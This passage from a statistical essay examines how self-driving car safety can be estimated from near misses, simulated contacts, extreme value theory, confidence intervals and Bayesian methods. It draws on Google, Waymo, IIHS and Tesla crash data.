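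The study does support using near misses to rank drivers. In a statistical model, drivers had 23% more crashes for each additional near-crash. Guo and colleagues also report that crashes and near-crashes rise together across lighting, weather and road conditions, with a near-perfect correlation in some cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared raw counts. People drive mostly in daylight, so daylight has the most crashes and the most near-crashes whether or not one predicts the other. A later Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, also supports their use but limits its conclusion to near-crashes of high and moderate severity.

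### Extreme value theory

Road safety researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crashes from close encounters, much as hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record from the heights of past floods. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) says that, unlike older conflict studies, this method doesn't assume a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes or require crash records. Researchers estimate the risk from how much the closeness of encounters varies.

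The method has four steps:

1. Record the closest approach in each encounter, such as the lowest time to collision.
2. Keep only the extreme values. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can divide the record into equal blocks, such as hours, and keep the closest encounter in each, or they can keep every encounter closer than a threshold.
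3. Fit a curve to the extreme values. For encounters past a threshold, the standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution.
4. Extend the curve to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash, and multiply the probability there by the number of encounters.

The curve in step 3 gives the probability that an encounter past the threshold goes at least *x* seconds beyond it:

*P* = (1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

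Here *σ* sets how quickly closer encounters become rare, and *ξ* sets the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/*σ*), so each further step towards a crash reduces the probability by the same proportion. A negative *ξ* makes very close encounters rarer than that, and a positive *ξ* makes them more common.

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds in 100,000 miles, and that *σ* is 0.2 seconds. A crash is 1.5 seconds past the threshold, so if *ξ* is zero, its probability is e^(−7.5), or about 0.00055 per encounter. The expected number of crashes is therefore 0.55 in 100,000 miles, or 5.5 per million. The table shows how this estimate changes when the shape parameter *ξ* is slightly different.

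| Shape (*ξ*) | Encounters below 1.0 seconds | Encounters below 0.5 seconds | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 56 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 82 | 7 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 107 | 17 | 3.7 |

The three curves differ by a factor of two at 1.0 seconds and by a factor of nearly 4,000 at zero. If *ξ* were −0.2, crashes would be impossible, because the time to collision could never fall below half a second. A researcher could probably tell the three curves apart with 1,000 encounters, but with only 100, the standard error of *ξ* would be about 0.1 and all three would be plausible.

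Even with a larger sample, the main assumption is still that a crash is simply a closer near miss. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit, placing all encounters on one spectrum with collisions at the extreme end. The 100-Car data give reason to doubt it. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers braked or swerved in all 377 near-crashes for which Guo and colleagues tabulate a reaction, but in only five of 14 crashes. Part of this difference is due to the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. But a driver who never looks up behaves differently from one who brakes late, so a curve fitted to late braking may not fit crashes in which the driver didn't brake.

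If safety drivers in supervised tests take over whenever the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, the record will contain few closer encounters, and the fitted curve will describe the car and the safety driver together. To assess the car alone, a company has to simulate those encounters without the takeover, which brings back the uncertainty about how other people would have reacted.

### Checks against real crashes

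The published checks are encouraging but limited. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), which applies extreme value theory to encounters in simulated traffic, cites earlier studies in which the theory predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models did. The theory's predictions could be more accurate than those of regression models and still be far from the true crash frequency.

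*Crashes and crash-surrogate events* models the ratio of crashes to near-crashes using the circumstances of each event. The model's predictions matched the observed crashes in naturalistic driving data reasonably well, but the test used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. A model of this type also reproduces the total number of crashes in the data used to fit it, so a matching total is weak evidence that the model predicts well unless researchers check it on new events.

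*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking how severe situations are but not for estimating absolute risk. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation with crashes changes with the place, the threshold and the design of the study. The paper argues that extreme value theory does not solve this, because researchers can hardly verify their assumptions about the tail. The 100-Car results fit this judgement well. Near-crashes helped identify risky drivers and conditions, but using a single ratio to estimate the number of crashes gave badly wrong results.

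Near misses are least reliable for estimating an absolute crash rate, which a comparison with human drivers requires. They are more useful to an engineer who only needs to rank two software versions by how well they handle junctions.

### Whether the ratio transfers to machines

All the ratios above are based on data about people. On Robohub, Templeton argued that people and robots crash in different ways. Many human crashes need two things to go wrong at once. Almost every driver has looked away to adjust the radio, looked up to find traffic slowing, and braked just in time. A crash happens when the driver looks up too late. He expected a robot's crashes to come mostly from a single cause.

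The 100-Car data partly support his account of people. Guo and colleagues found an average of 2.9 contributing factors in crashes with a vehicle ahead and 2.3 in near-crashes, a difference that Seacrist and colleagues (2020) also note. Across all types of conflict, however, the averages were almost the same, at 2.0 for crashes and 2.1 for near-crashes.

If Templeton is right, human drivers have many near misses before they crash. Someone who often looks away from the road, for example, will stop late many times before hitting something. A self-driving car with a single serious fault may crash without any earlier near misses. Suppose its software recognises every ordinary vehicle but does not register an overturned lorry as an obstacle. The car can drive for a million miles with comfortable gaps, and then hit the first overturned lorry it meets at full speed. Nothing in its earlier driving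 would have predicted that crash, because the software handled every earlier encounter correctly.

Templeton found undetected faults of this sort more frightening than the 272 faults that Google's system caught. He was particularly concerned about cars driven by trained neural networks, because their programmers only partly understand how the networks work and may find it harder to tell when something is wrong.

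Some undetected faults do show up as near misses. If the software sometimes registers pedestrians a second late, the car will brake late for many of them before it hits one. Even a complete failure to detect an object causes harm only when the object is in the car's way. Templeton made a similar point about the faults that Google's system did detect, comparing them to a person who briefly stops paying attention, usually without crashing. Near misses can therefore reveal frequent, partial faults but are least useful for finding rare, total ones.

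The argument for applying the human crash-to-near-miss ratio to self-driving cars is strongest when other people create the danger. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 2 seconds whether a person or a computer is driving the car behind. With the same brakes and road surface, the braking distance is also the same. Other people's mistakes cause much of the danger any car faces, and a test fleet encounters them about as often as human drivers on the same roads would.

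But the ratio of near-crashes to crashes also depends on how the threatened driver responds. The ratio for human drivers should transfer best to automated cars in conflicts with a vehicle behind, because a person has to brake whether or not the car ahead is automated. The 100-Car study had about six near-crashes for every crash of that type. Even for these conflicts, the ratio could be wrong if automated cars stop in unexpected places.

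In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the automated car does the braking, and the human ratio of crashes to near misses could predict too many crashes or too few. Dingus and colleagues found that drivers were inattentive in 13 of the 14 rear-end crashes they examined. A computer doesn't get distracted, so it should turn fewer of its close calls into crashes, as long as it detects the vehicle ahead. If it fails to detect that vehicle, it won't brake. A single ratio would hide the difference between conflicts where the car detects the vehicle and those where it doesn't.

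### A safety margin for automated cars

*A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for assessing the risk of automated cars from ordinary driving, without waiting for near misses. The researchers use recorded traffic to simulate what would have happened if other people had driven worse, for example by reacting later, not seeing the automated car until it was close, losing attention for a moment, or running a stop sign. They increase the size of the mistake step by step. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest mistake that gives more than a negligible chance of a collision.

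In the earlier braking example, the car behind collides if its driver takes more than 1.2 seconds to react. If the driver actually took 0.8 seconds, the margin was 0.4 seconds. It would have been larger if the automated car had braked more gently. A fleet whose margins are usually small depends on other people to drive well, even if it hasn't had a crash yet.

Outsiders can use the method without the car's software. They can get a lower bound on the margin by assuming that the automated car doesn't react to the other person's mistake, and an upper bound by assuming that it reacts as well as possible. This would suit insurers and regulators. Some of the researchers work for the insurer Swiss Re.

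When Zanardi and colleagues deliberately made the car drive worse, the margin shrank, as it should. The margin did not differ clearly between fast and slow roads, although simulated collisions were more severe on fast roads. These tests used CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios, so they do not show whether fleets with smaller margins later have more crashes. To convert the margin into a crash rate, analysts would need to know how often people make each mistake, and they would still have to count the automated car's own mistakes separately.

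A company could test a near-miss measure directly by using one year's near misses to predict the next year's crashes, publishing the forecast for each type of conflict, and comparing it with the crashes that occur. It would have to separate crashes in which others hit its cars from those in which its cars hit something, because a good forecast of the first kind is little evidence that the measure can predict the second.

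### Comparing near misses with near misses

A company can avoid predicting crashes by comparing its cars' near misses with those of human drivers. In the 100-Car study, people had 214 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 189 to 238. (Dingus and colleagues counted 293 of these near-crashes. Guo and colleagues counted 380, but apparently over more miles, so the rate hardly changes.) They had 8.7 crashes of the same type per million miles, with an interval from 4.4 to 13. The method is attractive because the near-crash rate is uncertain by about 11%, compared with about 49% for the crash rate.

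This comparison assumes that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for people and machines, although nobody needs to know what the ratio is. Suppose an automated car has half as many near misses per mile as people do, but each is three times as likely to end in a crash. Judged by its near misses, the car would look twice as safe as human drivers, even though it would crash 1.5 times as often.

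The definition of a near-crash also favours some driving styles. It requires an evasive manoeuvre, so a car that habitually brakes hard will have many near-crashes, while one that fails to detect a hazard may have none. Dingus and colleagues used a separate category, the proximity conflict, for vehicles that came extraordinarily close without anyone reacting, apparently because nobody was aware of the danger. They grouped proximity conflicts with the lesser incidents. A comparison limited to near-crashes would leave these conflicts out, though they may be the most important events in an automated car's log.

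Someone would have to check the video behind California's new hard-braking reports before comparing them with the human rate. The state's threshold of 5 metres per second squared is about 0.51 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is almost the same as one of the 100-Car triggers, which was 0.5 g with a time to collision of 4 seconds or less. But fewer than one in ten of the moments that analysts reviewed in that study were real safety events. Dingus and colleagues found that vehicles moved in almost the same way in near-crashes as in common, harmless situations, so a person had to check the video to distinguish them.

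## How much a small number of events can show

A car that drove the same roads with the same software for two years would probably have a different number of simulated contacts each year, because they depend partly on luck, for example on whether a cyclist is in the way when the car misjudges a turn. Google's cars had five simulated contacts in 2015, but with different luck they could have had two or nine.

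Statisticians usually describe rare events like these with the Poisson distribution. If a car has contacts at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, and each contact is independent of the others, the probability of exactly *k* contacts in *m* miles is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*λm*) (*λm*)^*k* / *k*!

The expected number of contacts is *λm*, and the actual count typically differs from it by about the square root of *λm*. A count of 100 is therefore uncertain by about 10%, and a count of five by about 45%.

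A confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with a count. For five events, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 expected events. There would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing five or more events if 1.6 were expected, and the same chance of seeing five or fewer if 11.7 were expected. The table applies this method to Google's report.

| Period | Simulated contacts | Miles | 95% interval, contacts per million miles | The same, miles per contact |
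|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 13 | 424,331 | 16 to 52 | 19,000 to 61,000 |
| 2014 only | 8 | 53,400 | 65 to 295 | 3,400 to 15,500 |
| 2015 only | 5 | 370,900 | 4.4 to 31.5 | 32,000 to 228,000 |

The interval for 2015 includes Templeton's guess that human drivers touch something once per 100,000 miles. It also includes rates three times as high and less than half as high. A car that matched Templeton's human rate would have five or more contacts over the distance driven in 2015 31% of the time.

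The interval just excludes his rate for crashes known to insurers, one per 250,000 miles. But it would include that rate if one of the five replays was wrong, making the true count four. The result also depends on the method of calculation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, use a simpler formula that adds and subtracts 1.96 times the square root of the count. For five events, it gives 1.7 to 25 per million miles, which includes the insurers' rate. For counts below 30, they suggest an exact interval, like those in the table.

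Google's figures show a difference between 2014 and 2015. The intervals for the two years don't overlap, and if the rate had been constant, the chance of eight or more of the 13 contacts falling in the 2014 miles would be about one in 20,000. Either the cars improved, or they drove easier routes, or Google judged its replays differently. The interval for the whole period is for an average of two very different rates, so it doesn't describe the cars' rate in either year.

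All these intervals are probably too narrow, because contacts are not fully independent. If a confusing lane closure on a test route causes three contacts in a week, the engineers learn about one fault, but the formula counts three independent events. The calculation also assumes that every replay verdict is correct.

### Google's run without a contact

Google's claim of more than 230,000 miles without a simulated contact refers to May to October 2015, when its cars drove about 236,600 miles.

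When a run has no contacts, the usual upper limit on the contact rate is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing none. At a rate of *λ* contacts per mile, the probability of no contacts in *m* miles is e^(−*λm*), which equals 0.05 when *λm* is 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 236,600 miles gives a limit of 12.7 contacts per million miles, or one per 79,000 miles. From this run, we therefore can't rule out that the car has contacts more often than Templeton's human drivers. Google would have needed about 300,000 miles without a contact to rule that out.

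Even this limit is too generous, because it holds only if Google chose the stretch in advance. If the car never improves and five contacts fall at random over 370,900 miles, the longest gap between contacts averages about 150,000 miles. A gap of at least 236,600 miles would occur somewhere in the year about 4% of the time, whereas a stretch of that length chosen in advance would be free of contacts 0.6% of the time.

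A 4% chance is still low, so the cars may really have been better that summer. The evidence would have been stronger if Google had announced in April that it would start counting from a particular software release.

### Deaths and modest improvements

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a perfect test record takes an enormous distance to mean much. Kalra and Paddock start from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The probability of driving one mile without a death is then *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *R*^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than this, *R*^*n* has to fall to 0.05:

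*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that its cars are less deadly than the average human driver, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have to go 12.5 years without a death. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would pass this test 5% of the time, by design. Even a fleet half as deadly would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human death rate would pass 74% of the time.

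Once self-driving cars have been involved in some deaths, showing that they are modestly safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

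Rearranging their formula shows that the number of events needed depends only on the size of the improvement. For a car that is better by a fraction *A*, it is about (2.49 × (1 − *A*)/*A*)². The table converts this number into miles of driving for deaths and for contacts, using Templeton's human rate of ten contacts per million miles and an 80% chance of success.

| Improvement over people | Events needed | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting contacts |
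|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,230 | 215 billion | 235 million |
| 20% | 99 | 11 billion | 12 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1.1 billion | 1.2 million |

The last row is rough because the formula is unreliable for so few events. The table also treats the human rate as known exactly, as do Kalra and Paddock, who warn that this makes their distances too short. This is a serious problem for contacts, because the filmed drivers' rate is twice Templeton's. Driving 12 million miles to show a 20% improvement is of little use when the human rate is uncertain by a factor of two.

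Waymo has only recently driven the first of these distances without safety drivers. Its cars had covered 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately. The fleet added 50 million miles in its latest quarter, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion.

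### What minor contacts add

Soon after the RAND report came out, Bishop (2016) posted *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* to a mailing list on system safety. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, arguing that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal and will still be there in a driverless car. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough. RAND's table gives 1.6 million crash-free miles for the rate of reported crashes. Thomas replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

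Bishop's suggestion also depends on the self-driving car's crashes being about as severe as those of human drivers. Seat belts protect passengers equally well in either kind of car, but they don't protect pedestrians, and a self-driving car that fails to detect an obstacle may hit it without braking.

Would-have-been accidents provide more events per mile, which is their main statistical advantage. In Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix, adding the 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones reduced the uncertainty in the overall contact rate from about 24% to 15%. Reaching the same precision with real contacts alone would have taken about 2.6 times as many miles.

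But the extra events were mostly light, and none fell in the two most severe classes. With no severe events in 6.1 million miles, the upper limit on their rate is 0.49 per million. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on Waymo's figures, gives the company's estimate that an average Phoenix driver has 0.10 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. The definitions differ somewhat, but Waymo's lack of severe events could not rule out a rate nearly five times that driver's. For deaths alone, it could not rule out a rate 45 times the national average.

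Most contacts in driverless service are light too. According to the same news report, 40% of Waymo's collisions in Phoenix changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Across all its cities, about 10.7% of the crashes Waymo reported between June 2025 and May 2026 involved any injury. If a software change halved the number of scrapes but doubled the number of serious crashes, the total could still fall. A company can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by calculating a separate interval for each severity class, although the intervals for the severe classes will be very wide.

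### When the software changes

The calculations so far assume that the car stays the same, but developers change the car in response to what they find in testing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, road testing supports a reliability claim only if the cars ran the same version of the software. A company that pools miles from several versions gets more events, but the average may not describe the version it wants to launch. If it uses only the latest version's miles, it may have almost no events.

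If Google had released new software every month in 2015, each version would have driven about 34,000 miles. At the year's average rate, 63% of versions would have had no simulated contacts, and the upper limit on the contact rate for each of those would have been 89 per million miles. A release that tripled the contact rate would have had about a one-in-four chance of completing its month without a contact. It would have raised the year's expected total only from five contacts to about six.

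A contact is the most informative event for judging a software version, but it also often leads engineers to replace that version, and they then have to start counting again. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about fatal crashes, after which a redesign could make the data obsolete.

They also give an argument for pooling data across software updates. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, separate from its machine-learning software, that can bring it to a safe stop. If this subsystem catches most of the main software's errors, the overall crash rate might stay roughly constant through many updates. They call this a first approximation because new software makes different errors, which the subsystem may be worse at catching.

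### Starting from other evidence

Besides road miles, a developer has evidence about its car from simulations, closed-track tests and checks on parts of the design. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the road record. An assessor starts with a prior, meaning how probable different crash rates seem before the road test, and updates it as the miles accumulate.

With very few events, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with that belief.

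In the main example, the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than the human rate. In the worst case, the car has a 90% chance of being exactly at the goal and a 10% chance of being just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test must multiply them by 2.1. If *p* is the human death rate per mile and *g* is the goal, then *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((*p* − *g*)*n*). Solving for *n* gives 69 million miles.

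The table shows how the required distance depends on the prior. Every row gives the distance needed to claim with 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. The rows for 50% prior confidence and for one death apply the same formulas to cases that Zhao and colleagues do not list.

| Method | Prior confidence in the goal | Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
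| Kalra and Paddock | Not used | 0 | 275 million |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10% | 0 | 476 million |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50% | 0 | 273 million |
| Zhao and colleagues | 90% | 0 | 69 million |
| Zhao and colleagues | 90% | 1 | 1.6 billion |

The reduction of some 200 million miles comes entirely from the prior. At 95% prior confidence, the method would require no road testing. Before accepting the shorter distance, a regulator would have to ask how anyone could be 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than people before it had driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple, verified safety subsystem and on the past record of similar systems, but they acknowledge that the problem of justifying a strong enough prior remains unsolved.

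A single death raises the distance so much because the method also assumes a floor, the lowest death rate that any car could achieve. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, though no test drive could show which floor is right. After a death, the worst case puts the safe cars at this floor, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car. With a floor a thousand times higher, the distance falls from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million.

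The same method works for contacts and requires far fewer miles. An assessor who was already 90% sure that a car touched things a hundred times less often than Templeton's human drivers would need about 75,000 miles without a contact. Google's run in 2015 was three times that long, but its cars had averaged one simulated contact per 6,700 miles the year before, so nobody could reasonably have started out 90% sure that the rate was one per ten million miles.

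Better statistics can't make up for a log that lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They find that if the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

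### Carrying old miles to a new version or city

A new city raises the same problem as new software, because the old miles are relevant but not fully representative. In a 2020 extension of their method, Zhao and colleagues ask how much more driving a car needs if it has already driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, or with one software version. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new city or version is no worse:

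- With complete confidence, the car needs no further miles.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more.
- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the car originally needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first calculation began with 90% confidence that the car met its goal, while the second makes no such direct claim about the new city and assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with independent evidence about the new city could do better by starting again. Even 1% doubt about an update means driving another 19 million miles.

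Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that evidence gathered before driving conditions change should count partially afterwards. Companies and regulators often either accept all of it or discard it. In the paper's example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 old driving situations without a failure replace only about 120 new ones, and additional old evidence helps less and less.

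In that example, conditions get easier and the software stays the same. Robotaxi companies usually expand from quiet suburbs to dense centres and freeways, while also updating their software. An assessor then has little reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse, so under this method the old miles count for little or nothing.

Another option is to adjust the test record to the new mix of roads, as Goodall did for Tesla's Autopilot. If a car has five contacts per million miles in the suburbs and 30 downtown, and 90% of its test miles are suburban, its overall rate is 7.5. In a service that drives half its miles downtown, the rate would be 17.5. The adjustment is easy if the company knows both rates, but in a test as long as Google's 2015 driving, the car would have had only about one contact downtown. The interval around that one contact would be so wide that the adjusted rate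 would be unreliable.

A good average can also hide poor results in one city. According to Clubic, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but 4% more in Austin. If Austin contributed only a small part of the study's 50 million miles, chance could explain the difference. Even so, the overall figure is weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers in Austin.

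If a car has never driven on a kind of road, there is no earlier rate to adjust for it. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled freeway construction sites. According to the news report on its Phoenix figures, federal data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so a crash count for the city would not have revealed the problem.

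## What happened when cars drove without a safety driver

Waymo's later driving allows a rough check on its 2020 count of contacts around Phoenix. Dividing the 47 real and simulated contacts by 6.1 million miles gives 7.7 per million. If the replays were right and nothing else changed, the cars should have had about eight contacts in their first million driverless miles. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported 20. ("Rider-only" is Waymo's term for driverless.)

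Nobody reported an injury in the first million miles without a safety driver, and Waymo (2023) presented this as evidence that its system was already reducing injuries. Nine of the 20 contacts caused no damage, and only two were comparable to the crashes in a national database, which covers crashes that the police recorded and in which at least one vehicle needed a tow.

| | 2020 count, mostly supervised | First million driverless miles |
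|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 47 (29 of them simulated) | 20 |
| Contacts per million miles | 7.7 | 20 |
| 95% interval | 5.7 to 10.2 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| Serious enough to set off an airbag | 8 | Not stated |
| Comparable to police-reported, tow-away crashes | Not stated | 2 |
| Between vehicles turning or crossing paths | 15 | 0 |

Chance alone doesn't explain the gap well. If the contact rate had been the same in both periods, there would have been only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of 20 or more of the 67 contacts happening in the million driverless miles. But the driving differed in several ways.

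The largest difference is probably location. The 2020 count covers suburbs of Phoenix, while the driverless miles include San Francisco, where human drivers have injury crashes about three times as often as in Phoenix's county. If Waymo drove half of the million miles in each city, and light contacts are also about three times as frequent in San Francisco, the expected number would rise from about eight to 16. Chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 20. Newer software should have reduced the number, since Waymo had learned from the 2019 takeovers.

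The driverless cars may also have done more parking. Eight of their 20 contacts were related to parking, whereas only two of the earlier 47 involved a reversing vehicle, which usually happens in car parks. Without these contacts, the rates are 12 per million miles for the driverless cars and 7.4 for the earlier driving, a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. This adjustment is rough because the two categories don't match exactly. But it fits the severity figures, because nearly all the excess is in light contacts. Two tow-away crashes are unsurprising when the earlier rate implies 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles.

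We therefore can't tell from the gap whether Waymo's replays were wrong. The 2020 count would have matched the driverless rate if it had included 122 contacts, 75 more than Waymo found. The replays showed no contact in more than 27,000 disengagements, so errors in fewer than 0.3% of them would account for the difference. It's also possible that every replay was right and the move to San Francisco explains the gap. A cleaner test would compare supervised and driverless cars with the same software on the same streets in the same months.

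The absence of contacts between turning or crossing vehicles is also ambiguous. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 2.5 in a million miles, and there would be none about 9% of the time by chance. Waymo may have improved how the software handles junctions, or the replays may have exaggerated these conflicts, which account for almost half of the simulated contacts.

Waymo's driverless cars touched things 20 times per million miles, about as often as the filmed human drivers did and more than twice the rate the 2020 count had suggested. Yet their injury record soon looked much better than that of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million driverless miles, compared with 2.80 for people. Waymo's cars had about three injury crashes over that distance,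 where human drivers would have had about 20.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent comparison in July 2026, using the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After removing hundreds of duplicates, its researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. They read the accounts of the rest and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, for example, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

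In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to be police-reportable or "maybe" reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with about 4 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Reclassifying a few borderline crashes would not change these results, because Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate and the researchers found 64. Chance can't explain the difference either, since the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. The comparison may even understate Waymo's advantage, because IIHS estimates that people don't report around half of all crashes, while its researchers counted every Waymo crash that a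 reasonable person would have reported.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

The main weakness is the mileage data, which Waymo supplied. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else, and they limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied. They say that reading every account by hand will not remain practical as fleets grow.

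The types of crash in Waymo's 2020 count predicted this later record better than the total did. None of the 47 contacts involved leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, although such crashes make up 20% of police-reported human crashes on similar urban roads. IIHS later found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts in the 2020 count, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

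The 6.1 million miles in the 2020 count did not include every kind of crash that could happen. There was no contact, real or simulated, in which a Waymo car struck a pedestrian, but in January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries (Fortune, 2026).

### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo's own figures cover many more miles, with over 220 million driven without a human driver by the end of March 2026 in the five areas it analysed. Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

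Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports Waymo's estimates that, over the 271 million miles to the end of June, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 841 fewer injury crashes of any kind. Combined with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, the figure of 841 implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes (0.7 per million miles) where human drivers would have had about 1,030 (3.8 per million miles). Waymo also claims 93% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

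Waymo chose the human benchmark and did the analysis, so these figures deserve more caution than those from IIHS. But IIHS researchers classified the crashes themselves and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. Both results depend on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, but an error large enough to erase the reduction seems very unlikely.

### Tesla's supervised robotaxis

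Safety drivers do not prevent every crash. IIHS attributed 25 police-reportable crashes to Waymo cars under supervision, but it could not calculate a rate because it had no matching mileage. Commentators have drawn much stronger conclusions from crashes involving Tesla's supervised robotaxis.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Its safety drivers sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car with a switch but had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla reported 14 crashes to federal regulators in roughly the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

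Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and gets one crash per 57,000 miles. The mileage estimate comes from Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Gioino compares the result with Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and with a national figure of one crash per 500,000 miles. Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people by Tesla's figure, and almost nine times as often by the national one.

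The conclusion changes again with the human rates from filmed driving:

| Human rate | Crashes per million miles | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| National figure, one per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Filmed drivers, police-reportable crashes | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Filmed drivers, all crashes | 20.2 | 16.2 | 0.9 |

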